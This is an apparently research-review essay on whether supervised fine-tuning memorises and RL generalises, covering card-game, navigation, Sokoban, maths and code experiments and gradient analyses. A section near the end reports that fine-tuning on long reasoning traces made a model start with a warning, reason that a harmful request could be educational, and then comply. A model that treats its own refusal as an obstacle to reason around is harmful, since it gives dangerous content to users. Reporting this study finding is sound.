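The model receives four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the changed-rule test, they count as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt always includes the current rule.

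If the queen counts as 10, one way to make 24 from the hand Q, 6, 4, 2 is 10 + 6 + 4 × 2. If the queen counts as 12 instead, that formula is illegal because the hand no longer contains a 10, and replacing the 10 with 12 gives 26. A correct answer is now 12 + 6 + 4 + 2. A model that repeats its old answer fails, as does one that reads the new value but keeps the old arithmetic. The test works like a semantic rewrite of a programming problem.

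The model has up to five attempts at each hand and succeeds if any attempt is correct. After a failed attempt, it sees its earlier answers and a message from an automatic checker. During RL, the model gets 5 points for a correct formula, loses 1 for a legal formula with the wrong total, and loses 2 for a formula with numbers that are not in the hand. The SFT examples in the main experiments contain only a prompt and one correct answer.

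### The navigation task

In the other task, the model follows written directions through city streets, choosing at each step whether to turn, move forward or stop. Under the training rule, it turns by naming a compass direction, as in `turn_direction(north)`. Under the changed rule, it uses left, right, slightly left or slightly right instead. Chu and colleagues built 1,000 training routes in New York. One version of the task describes the landmarks in words, and another shows street photographs.

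### Results under the changed rules

The card scores in the table are the share of hands solved within five attempts. The navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Shared starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
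| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL raised every score and SFT lowered every one. However, scoring single steps makes the navigation results look better than scoring whole routes would, because a route succeeds only if every step is right. With images, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the changed rule.

Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed the images. After training on black cards, RL raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. For navigation, they tested the models trained on New York routes on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. The starting checkpoint completed three routes (16.7%), the RL model 14 (77.8%) and the SFT model two (11.1%), so RL's gain was large but SFT's loss was a single route.

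Memorisation poorly describes what SFT did in the image version of the card game. A model that had memorised the training answers should do well under the training rule, but none of the SFT runs scored above 30%, although the team tried many learning rates and froze different parts of the model. More SFT also made the model worse at recognising the cards. RL made it better, but the RL reward for the image version deducted 1.5 points for misread cards, so the training directly encouraged accurate reading.

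### Where RL failed

Chu and colleagues also tried RL on the card game without SFT first, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers that contained no formula for the checker to score. In one example it began a Python program to search through all the combinations, which is a sensible way to solve the puzzle, but it ran out of space and earned no reward.

This starting model was the instruction-tuned version of Llama, according to the project's code page (LeslieTrue, 2025), so it was not strictly a base model. Chu and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that follow instructions poorly, because DeepSeek had made RL work on a different model without a supervised stage.

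RL also failed after too much SFT. One navigation checkpoint had so much SFT that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the changed rule, and RL did not restore its performance. In one failure, the instruction was to turn right to face northwest and the prompt listed only left and right turns as valid actions, but the model answered `turn_direction(northwest)`.

The reward probably explains this. RL trained the model under the compass rule, where that answer was correct, so nothing encouraged the model to recheck the list of actions. The amount of SFT before RL therefore matters. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* that a comparison of the two methods from one fixed checkpoint is incomplete.

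### How much did RL generalise?

On the text card game, RL's gain under the changed rule was only 3.5 percentage points. The original test may have used 234 hands, because Jin and colleagues used that many when they repeated the experiment with the same model, and the original scores correspond exactly to 27 hands out of 234 before further training, 35 after RL and eight after SFT. With 234 hands, the standard error of the difference between the first two scores would be about three points, so RL's gain could easily be due to chance. SFT's loss of 19 hands is much harder to explain by chance.

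The gain was similar in size in the image version, which makes a real effect more likely. But it also depended on letting the model attempt each hand repeatedly. The team varied the number of attempts in a separate comparison.

| Attempts allowed | Gain from RL under the changed rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 points |
| 3 | 2.15 points |
| 5 | 2.99 points |
| 10 | 5.99 points |

RL barely helped when the model had only one attempt. Chu and colleagues conclude that more checking improves generalisation. The model may have learned to use the checker's messages, but extra attempts also help any model whose answers vary, just as pass@k rises with k. A comparison with the same number of attempts but no messages would separate the two explanations.

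Less of RL's gain carried over to the changed rule in the card game than in navigation. A table in Jin and colleagues' paper shows that RL gained 15.3 points on the text card game and 15.0 on text navigation under the training rule. Under the changed rule, it gained 3.5 and 11.0 points, or about 23% and 73% as much.

The two methods also had equal computing budgets, which is not the same as equal amounts of training. For a model with N parameters, Chu and colleagues count 6N operations for each token of training and 2N for each token the model processes while generating its own attempts. They estimate that RL on the card game processes six such tokens for every token it trains on:

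- SFT: 6N per training token
- RL: 6N + 6 × 2N = 18N per training token

For the same budget, the SFT copy therefore trained on three times as many tokens after the shared starting point. In navigation, the ratio was 2.7. This comparison is fair for a developer deciding how to use a fixed budget, but it is less suitable for testing what each method teaches, because the extra training gives SFT more opportunity to overwrite earlier abilities. A better test would also compare copies that had reached the same score under the training rule.

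### Did SFT memorise?

The most striking result, the fall in navigation from 80.8% to 1.3%, may have little to do with the ability to navigate. A typical instruction is "First, turn left to face east." The correct turn is "east" under the training rule and "left" under the changed rule. Both words are in the instruction, so the model can get the turn right by copying one of them. The changed-rule score for turns then measures whether the model copies the right kind of word, although Chu and colleagues describe the rule change as a test of spatial knowledge.

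A model whose only mistake was using the old names for turns should still get the forward steps right, because `forward()` is valid under both rules. But every route printed in the paper begins with a turn, and an attempt ends after two failures at the same step, so such a model would usually fail before it could move. That would explain a score so close to zero.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on the card game and a box-pushing puzzle. They gave fine-tuned models new instructions but scored the answers by the old rule. On the puzzle, and for a Llama model on the card game, success rates were close to those under the original instructions. These models could still do the original task but ignored the new instructions.

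For navigation, then, it would be more accurate to say that SFT makes the model stop reading the rule. The starting checkpoint already followed the changed rule on four out of five steps. RL improved that ability, while more SFT nearly destroyed it. Neither method trained on the changed rule, so the model can't have learned it from the reward during RL.

The card game gives SFT more opportunity to memorise answers. According to Lin and colleagues, its SFT dataset has 800,000 examples. The text version doesn't show suits, so with 13 ranks there are at most 13⁴ = 28,561 ordered hands of four cards. Each one therefore appears at least 28 times on average. A model could score well under the training rule by memorising a table of hands and formulas, but that table would be useless once the face cards changed value.

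Unfamiliar arithmetic could also lower the score. Every changed-rule test hand includes a face card, so the model has to calculate with 11, 12 or 13, which were never card values in training. Jin and colleagues analysed their own models' errors and found that SFT made the models worse at converting face cards to the new values, which supports the idea that the old rule persisted. Making every face card worth 7 would be a cleaner test, because it would change the rule without introducing new numbers.

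The sample prompts printed for the changed card rule give the new values at the top, but the old rule that face cards count as 10 still appears in the section on the answer format. This is probably a slip in the illustrations, because Jin and colleagues' template inserts the current rule at that point. If the actual test prompts contained the same contradiction, a model that used the old values would have been following part of its instructions.

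Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but in their main results they measure only accuracy under a changed rule. That is closer to what Zhang and colleagues call harmful memorisation. To measure copying, they would have to compare the wrong answers with the training answers, for example by counting how often the SFT model still gives 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 for Q, 6, 4, 2. Yang and colleagues' reversion measure makes the same kind of comparison for code.

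The paper also attributes the failure to SFT itself and not to the training data, because in an additional experiment performance under the changed rule still fell when the SFT examples included wrong attempts and the checker's messages. But those examples all used the same rule, so the model could still fit them without using the line about face cards. Later experiments that varied the rule during SFT had much better results.

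### From cards and streets to code

Neither task involves writing programs. Chu and colleagues ran no code experiments, but they cite an earlier study of how the two stages interact in code models, *Unlock the Correlation between Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024). The SFT answers used by Chu and colleagues were also short structured records without a reasoning trace, unlike the training data for many current code models.

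The navigation failure has a close counterpart in programming. If a problem states that a library has renamed one of its functions and the model calls the function by its old name, the program fails every test even if its logic is correct. This counts as a failure of understanding under the behavioural definition, because the model didn't follow a stated requirement, but it doesn't mean the model has lost the ability to design an algorithm.

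The card game is a better model of the harder case, in which a changed requirement calls for a new solution. It gives fairly strong evidence that more SFT did harm, but only weak evidence that RL helped. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of SFT and PPO is the closest test of the claim on code, but it was too small to show whether the claim holds there.

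## Does the failure remain with varied prompts, longer training and more data?

The SFT examples in Chu and colleagues' card game all used the same rule, so a model could fit them without reading the rule. In later studies, researchers kept the usual SFT loss but changed the examples, the number of examples or the length of training. SFT then did much better, although the best examples usually came from a model that had already been trained with RL.

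### Varying the instructions

Lin and colleagues studied the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes across a grid onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 hands of cards, each with a correct formula, and 3,981 Sokoban positions, each with a correct next move. All the Sokoban positions came from 6 × 6 grids with one box.

They then tried two changes to the examples. The first was to vary the instructions. In each Sokoban example, four random words replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the prompt explained what each word meant. In the card game, the values of the face cards differed between examples, and the prompt stated them. A model can't fit such examples without using the rule in the prompt.

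The other change was to put a reasoning trace before each answer. Lin and colleagues generated the traces with copies of Qwen3-8B that they had first trained on the same tasks with RL. They sampled 16 answers to each problem and discarded the wrong ones.

For comparison, they trained other copies with GRPO. These copies first had ten steps of SFT on the traces, because the models received hardly any reward without it. The table shows success rates for the Llama model.

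| Training | Sokoban, original | Sokoban, moves named A to D | Sokoban, 10 × 10 grid, two boxes | Cards, original | Cards, face cards worth 7 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 92% | 0% | 8% | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 12% | 82% | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, traces | 99% | 32% | 24% | 96% | 93% | 86% | 18% |
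| SFT, both | 99% | 95% | 30% | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL | 43% | 18% | 2% | 92% | 83% | 76% | 37% |

Varied instructions almost completely fixed the failure on renamed moves. They also raised success from 0% to 72% when face cards were worth 7. Under Chu and colleagues' changed rule, which makes face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, success reached only 6%. Varied instructions help a model read the new values but not calculate with unfamiliar numbers.

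Traces raised success under that new rule to 86%, even when every training prompt contained the old rule. In a trace, the model probably writes out the value of each card before calculating, which gives it a step in which to incorporate the new values. In Sokoban, traces alone worked less well on renamed moves, and the model also needed varied instructions.

The comparison with RL is weak. After RL, the Llama model solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, compared with 92% after the simplest form of SFT. It had not learned the training task, so its low scores on the variants are poor evidence of how RL generalises. The reward may have contributed, because it gave full credit only for the expert's move, even when another move would also have led to a solution.

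The RL copies also seem to have trained with fixed instructions, so the closest SFT comparison is the version trained with fixed instructions and traces. In the card game, that version beat RL on every test except the five-card test with Llama. In Sokoban, when arbitrary symbols replaced the moves, Qwen solved 55% of the puzzles with RL and 22% with that SFT version.

Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test variants, which inflates the results in every row of the table by an unknown amount.

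Keeping the model close to its starting point worked much less well than training it on better examples. A strong penalty on changes to Qwen's parameters raised success on Sokoban with moves named A to D from 0% to 36%, but cut success on the original card game from 61% to 10%. The results for a second penalty, on changes to the model's output probabilities, are harder to trust. At two of its three strengths, Llama and Qwen have identical Sokoban scores in every column, which suggests a copying error.

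Neither puzzle involves programming. The equivalent for code would be to rename functions and parameters throughout the training examples and state the new names in each prompt. Chen and colleagues have come closest so far, with an even mix of original and rewritten problems, but their reported results contain too many inconsistencies to show whether the failure remains.

### Training for longer

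Stopping training too early can also make a model look worse than it would eventually become. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* by training Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs (640 updates) on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. The larger Qwen3-32B wrote the traces, which were filtered for correct final answers.

The table shows the model's scores during training, averaged over three runs. AIME24 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and IFEval has requests with checkable instructions, such as a required format.

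| Updates | Epochs | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per LiveCodeBench answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 800 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 14,700 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 39.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 21,400 |
| 80 | 1 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 18,800 |
| 160 | 2 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 16,600 |
| 640 | 8 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 12,600 |

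After 20 updates of training on mathematics, the model's coding score had fallen by more than half. By the end of training, it was 17 points above its starting level, although the training data contained no programming problems. The average answer length rose and then fell. The model apparently learned to write long answers before it learned to make progress in them, and some early answers probably failed because they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

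Ren and colleagues conclude that some reported failures of SFT come from too little training. Their figures support this more clearly for following instructions than for reasoning. After one epoch, the model was still below its starting point on IFEval, the instruction-following test, but it had already improved on mathematics, code and science. Reasoning scores were below their starting level after a full epoch mainly when the learning rate was five times smaller, a run in which LiveCodeBench fell to 34.4% and IFEval to 40.5%.

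Too little training can't explain the failures in the card game. When Lin and colleagues trained on answers alone, success under new instructions usually rose briefly and then fell to near zero. More training hurt with short answers and a fixed prompt, but helped with long traces.

Ren and colleagues also compared three schedules with the same number of updates.

| Examples | Epochs | Examples per update | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
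|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |

The last two schedules processed the same amount of text, but eight passes over 2,500 examples worked much better than one pass over 20,000. This is the opposite of what we would expect if SFT were memorisation, because repetition makes a model memorise. The researchers credit the first schedule's further advantage to its more varied data, but that schedule also processed eight times as many examples in total.

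Repetition did eventually do harm. Sixteen epochs caused no general decline when the learning rate fell gradually, but lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics, when the rate was constant and twice as high. Chen and colleagues' experiment with MBPP+, by comparison, used up to 120 epochs on 226 short solutions.

### The content of the examples

The same 14-billion-parameter model gave very different results when trained on other datasets of about the same size. One of these is Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in the card game. The table also includes a set of programming problems. All scores are from the end of training.

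| Training data | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with traces | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same problems and solutions, no traces | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Same problems, human-written solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with traces | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
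| Programming with traces | 95.7% | 60.3% | 66.9% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

(One of the paper's tables gives the untrained model 44.1% on GPQA-Diamond, but the others give 41.8%.)

Removing the traces while keeping the problems and final solutions eliminated nearly all of the gain on AIME24. The human-written solutions caused the largest drop, 17 points on LiveCodeBench. Ren and colleagues attribute this to low quality, since many of the human solutions are short and some omit steps. But the human solutions also differ in style from anything a Qwen model would write, whereas a Qwen model wrote the solutions in the third row. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of missing steps from that of unfamiliar style.

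The human-written solutions are closer than long traces to the data used in many older SFT studies and in the HMI experiments. Those experiments trained models on reference programs without any reasoning, so their results may apply to that kind of data rather than to SFT in general.

Countdown involves very little mathematics beyond arithmetic, but its traces show how to try a combination, abandon it and check the next one. Training on them raised the model's scores in competition mathematics, programming and science. By contrast, Chu and colleagues used a similar game to argue that SFT memorises. Ren and colleagues did not test the model on Countdown under a changed rule, so it may have learned general search habits but still ignore new instructions.

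### From code to mathematics

The programming set has 20,480 problems with traces written by QwQ-32B. Ren and colleagues removed traces that were incomplete or too long, but they don't mention checking whether the programs worked. Training on this set still raised the AIME24 score from 14.7% to 60.3%. This gain was 89% as large as the gain from training on mathematics.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT on code teaches only which program goes with which problem, because no stored program answers a competition math problem. It is weaker evidence that the model understands programs better. The model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 37.5% to 66.9%, but nobody has tested it on semantic rewrites or measured how closely its wrong answers resemble old solutions.

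Early tests can also mislead, even on the subject the model is being trained on. In this run, the LiveCodeBench score fell to 16.2% after half an epoch and was still slightly below its starting level after a full one. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that 20,000 programming examples had taught the model nothing. This was a single run, but the mathematics runs followed a similar pattern.

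The model's mathematical knowledge must have come mostly from pretraining, because neither the programming set nor Countdown teaches much competition mathematics. Training on Countdown alone produced about half of the AIME24 gain. Training changed how the model used what it already knew. Its average answer to an AIME24 problem grew from 3,900 tokens to 16,000, which leaves far more room to try an approach and correct it.

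However, longer answers weren't enough, because the model also had to learn to use the extra space. After 20 updates on the programming set, its answers averaged 23,300 tokens and only 10.0% were correct. To look for such learning in the mathematics run, Ren and colleagues counted phrases such as "let me recheck" or "edge case" in LiveCodeBench answers. In the final model, phrases about checking were more common in correct answers (6.7 per 1,000 tokens) than in incorrect ones (4.0). A phrase count can't establish that the model really checked its work, but the difference fits the view that SFT taught a method of working.

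A more direct test would be to sample many answers from the base model. If it solved most of the AIME24 problems at least once in 64 attempts, SFT would mainly have made an existing ability reliable. The paper reports only average success per sample, so we can't tell whether it did. The base model may also have seen the AIME24 problems in training, since they were public well before Qwen3's release in 2025, and Kocyigit and Yildirim found that SFT on clean data can restore access to leaked answers. Problems from a competition held after the base model's release would be a better test.

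Evidence from models with little or no pretraining also suggests that transfer depends on what a model learned before fine-tuning. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that such models could learn to write coherent reasoning about mathematics or code from fine-tuning data alone, but those trained on one failed at the other.

Code seemed to help with other kinds of reasoning even before long traces became common. Xinlu Zhang, Zhiyu Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models Reasoning*, fine-tuned six older base models on about 10,000 chatbot conversations. Conversations about code raised the average score on 12 reasoning tasks by 1.5 to 10.3 points more than the same number of general conversations did. These figures use the better of two proportions of code for each model.

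Where the code-trained version of Llama 2 13B was right and the general version was wrong, 91% of the correct answers were plain text rather than programs. But the clearest gains were on symbolic tasks that resemble programming exercises, such as reversing a list or joining the last letters of several words. On arithmetic word problems, code did not have the same advantage over general text.

Training on records of the steps a program takes as it runs may transfer more widely. In *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), further pretraining on such records raised Llama 3 8B's average on nine mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% to 63.4%, and also improved scores on logic puzzles and LiveCodeBench. This training was not SFT, but the gains remained after instruction tuning.

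RL on code also transfers imperfectly. In tests for the reasoning model *Falcon-H1R* (2026), RL on code alone gave 70.8% on a later version of LiveCodeBench and 79.2% on the 2025 AIME problems. RL on mathematics alone gave 68.6% and 83.1%. Both models did well in both subjects, and each scored slightly higher than the other in the subject it was trained on. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern with SFT.

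### Weak models and the loss of safety

After eight epochs of training on the same mathematics traces, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 9.1% to 7.0% on LiveCodeBench. Its answers to AIME24 and LiveCodeBench problems averaged almost 30,000 tokens, close to the limit, so many probably never reached a conclusion. In one answer, the model found the right candidates early and then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times.

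The small model had learned to imitate the style of careful reasoning without being able to carry it out. Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark. This overstates the failure, because their table shows its score rising from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

Parameter count doesn't reliably show whether a model is strong enough. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but had lower scores before training, and training on Countdown traces raised its MATH500 score by less than one point. When studies are compared, SFT may appear to memorise in one of them only because the base model was too weak to learn more. The positive results are also limited to models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, since the largest that Ren and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters.

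Training on long traces also made the 14-billion-parameter model less safe. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4.1 gave the highest harm score. The share rose from 20.0% before training to 53.7% after SFT on mathematics with traces, but only to 23.3% after SFT on the same problems without them. The model often began with a warning, reasoned that the request could serve an educational purpose, and then complied.

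None of the mathematics problems required harmful content, so this too is a kind of generalisation. The researchers suggest that the traces teach a model to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and that it then treats a refusal as another obstacle. They tested safety only after training on mathematics. The programming traces contain the same kind of persistent search and might have a similar effect, so a developer who fine-tunes on them should repeat the safety tests.

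### As many answers as RL

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same mathematics problems for the same number of updates. SFT reached 66.0% on AIME24 and GRPO only 19.7%, but SFT trained on traces from a much stronger model, while GRPO learned only from the base model's own attempts. In a fairer comparison, both methods would learn from similar answers.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other subjects, such as science, planning and common sense. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. But RL sampled eight answers to each problem, while SFT datasets usually contain only one.

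They therefore enlarged the SFT dataset in stages. It first had one correct answer per problem, then as many correct answers as RL had produced (39,623), and finally as many answers, right or wrong, as RL had produced in total (138,264). The last dataset included 98,641 wrong answers, which SFT trained the model to imitate. Some answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others from the model already trained with RL.

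| Source of the SFT answers | About one correct answer per problem | About 138,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| 90% Qwen3-14B, 10% RL-trained model | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% Qwen3-14B, 90% RL-trained model | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

With enough answers from the RL-trained model, SFT matched RL's score of 43.8, and the best mixture beat it by 0.6 points. That lead is about the size of its standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Hou and colleagues also compared several mixtures on the test benchmarks, which biases the best score upward. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. It is safest to treat both results as ties.

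The source of the answers mattered more than their number. SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B alone scored seven points below RL, even with the largest dataset. The successful datasets consisted mostly of answers from the RL-trained model, so SFT was copying a model that RL had already improved. This is good evidence that imitation can pass on what a model gains from RL, but it doesn't show that a developer could have achieved the same result without running RL first.

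The other replies depend on RL in a similar way. Lin and colleagues' traces came from an RL-trained model, and Ren and colleagues used traces from Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, which also went through RL. The SFT loss evidently does not prevent generalisation, but the generalisation is partly due to the training of the models that produced the examples.

When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 wrong answers with correct ones, the average barely changed, going from 43.7 to 43.4. Qwen3-32B judged the intermediate steps to be entirely or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of the wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 82%. Wrong answers may do more harm in code than in mathematics, because a single faulty line can make a program fail every test.

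### Was it the format of the answers?

Some of the scores behind these averages are too low to measure reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so random guessing would give about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a variant of it. The scorer probably failed to find an answer in the expected format. For example, the RL training prompts required the final answer in a box, and other benchmarks may require a different format.

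These two benchmarks account for about 6.3 of the 8.9 points separating that SFT model from RL. On the other ten, RL averages 44.7. SFT with one answer per problem averages 41.7 when trained on Qwen3-14B's answers, and 44.5 when trained on the best small mixture, which took 70% of its answers from the RL-trained model. So SFT had almost caught up with RL on those ten benchmarks before it was trained on any extra answers.

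RL's gain is also concentrated in a few benchmarks. Four of the 12 account for almost nine of its ten points, and the average improvement on the other eight is 1.7 points. The untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, so some of the gain may come from stating answers in a form the scoring program can read. Reliable formatting matters in practice, but most readers won't take the claim that RL generalises to mean better formatting. Rescoring the same answers with a more tolerant program would separate improvements in formatting from improvements in the answers themselves.

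### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to the variety of methods it contains. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each training answer and grouped the labels into 138 categories, such as generating functions or proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and most were rare. The dataset from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods with one answer per problem and 132 with eight.

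Programming has rare methods too. Most training solutions to the even-numbers problem would use the one-line sum, and only a few would keep a running total. If a new problem requires stopping as soon as the total passes 100, a model that has seen the running total can adapt it easily, whereas the one-line sum has no obvious place to check the total and stop.

Coverage increased partly because the threshold for it was fixed. A method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset, so a dataset eight times larger will cover more methods even if their proportions stay the same.

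In a more informative experiment, Hou and colleagues trained a model only on answers that used the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times, compared with 550 for the model trained on all methods, a drop of 17%. Its correct answers used them 40 times instead of 108, a drop of 63%. Lack of practice with rare methods could explain the larger drop, but so could a general fall in accuracy, and the paper doesn't give the two models' overall scores in this experiment.

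In another test, the model saw every problem eight times, either with eight different answers or with fewer answers repeated to make up eight. Scores fell as the number of different answers fell. This is compatible with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition helps, because they compared returning to the same problems with moving on to new ones, whereas Hou and colleagues compared old and new answers to the same problems. Both results fit the rule of returning to each problem several times, with a different solution each time if possible.

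Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about a very small transformer. Each training question contains several clues, each leading to its own correct answer. The SFT examples nearly always show one of these answers and rarely the others. At test time, a question contains only one clue, and the model must give that clue's answer.

After one training step, both SFT and RL do well on the original questions, because any correct answer counts. SFT mostly strengthens the model's attention to the common clue, while RL strengthens it to all the clues, so RL succeeds whichever clue appears in the test. Let K be the number of correct answers to each question. SFT succeeds if the tested answer makes up at least 1/log K of the training examples, but it is right at most half the time if that share is 1/K or less. With 1,000 correct answers, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%.

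The result depends on generous assumptions about RL. The theorem's idealised RL uses the exact average reward over all possible answers, so it learns from a rare method even if the model would almost never try it. Real RL learns only from the attempts the model samples. The theorem also assumes that pretraining has already connected every clue with its answer, so fine-tuning only has to direct the model's attention. It therefore describes only how training can draw out knowledge the model already has.

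The theorem also does not fully explain why more data helped. Its condition depends on a method's share of the examples, and sampling more answers from the same model produces more examples of a rare method without increasing its expected share. A more direct test of the explanation would keep the dataset the same size and raise the proportion of rare methods.

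## Why might imitation favour surface patterns?

SFT might teach a model what solutions look like instead of how they work. One possible reason is that the training data has too few examples of rare solution methods. The table lists five other possible reasons. Researchers have tested each of them by changing something about the training, but some of the supporting evidence is only correlational.

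| Possible reason | What researchers changed | What they only correlated | Tested on code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT gives most weight to tokens the model finds unlikely | The weight of each token in the loss | Training method and token probabilities | Yes, on ordinary benchmarks |
| The reference answers differ from what the model would write | The source of the answers | Forgetting and distance from the original model | Only as an older skill the model might lose |
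| Some training problems are too hard | The problems in the training set | Difficulty and gradient size | No |
| The model copies the form of a reasoning trace | The order, content and selection of traces | Training loss and later performance | No |
| The examples don't state the rule they use | The format of the examples | Wording and types of error | No |

None of these researchers gave their models semantic rewrites of programming problems, so it is an inference that any of the explanations accounts for harmful memorisation in code.

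### The weight of unlikely tokens

SFT and RL look like different kinds of training, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, write their gradients in the same form. A gradient, written ∇, gives the direction and strength of a change to the model's parameters. In RL it is an average over the model's own answers:

∇J(RL) = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π(· | x)

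SFT increases log π(y* | x), where y* is the reference answer. Let 1[y = y*] equal 1 if y is the reference and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by π(y | x) turns the SFT gradient into an average over the model's own answers as well:

∇ log π(y* | x) = Σ over all y of π(y | x) × (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

= E[(1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) ∇ log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π(· | x)

SFT is equivalent to RL that rewards only an exact copy of the reference. The reward is 1/π(y* | x), the inverse of the probability the model assigns to the reference, so it is very large when that probability is low. Wu and colleagues argue that these large rewards make training unstable and cause overfitting.

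The proposed remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability p that the model currently gives that token. The ordinary loss has a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. DFT changes that size to p(1 − p).

| Probability of the reference token | Gradient size, SFT | Gradient size, DFT |
|---|---|---|
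| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT changes the unlikely token's logit about ten times as strongly as the likely one's, and DFT roughly reverses this. But the SFT gradient on the logit never exceeds 1, so the 1/p weight alone doesn't make it explode. When we average over the model's own answers, the small chance of sampling an unlikely reference exactly cancels its large weight. The more convincing part of the argument is that SFT makes its largest changes where the model gives the reference the lowest probability.

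The derivation also supports DFT only loosely, because it concerns the probability of a whole answer, while DFT weights each token separately. When Wu and colleagues weighted the loss by the whole answer's probability, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, slightly below its 15.9% before training. With each token weighted separately, it averaged 31.6%.

They also tried both losses on correct answers that the model had written itself.

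| Source of the training answers | Ordinary loss | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Public mathematics dataset | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| The model's own correct answers | 24.0% | 35.4% |

Changing the loss added 11 to 14 points, and changing the source of the answers added 4 to 6. However, part of DFT's advantage might disappear if each model gave only its most probable answer. Wu and colleagues sampled the test answers at random from the model's full distribution, and DFT makes random errors less common by pushing many token probabilities towards 0 or 1.

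For the code test, three models were fine-tuned on 10,000 highly rated answers to general chatbot requests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 102 of HumanEval's 164 problems before training, 90 after ordinary SFT and 111 after DFT. Because the training data was not a set of programming problems, this mostly shows that DFT preserved the model's coding ability better than SFT did, and gives little evidence about what a model learns from reference programs.

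DFT could even make semantic rewrites harder to learn. If a rewritten solution uses `!=` where the model predicts `==`, and the model assigns `!=` a probability of 0.01, DFT reduces the gradient on that token to a hundredth of its usual size. DFT showed a similar weakness in a test on factual questions, where it lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1% while ordinary SFT raised it to 36.6%.

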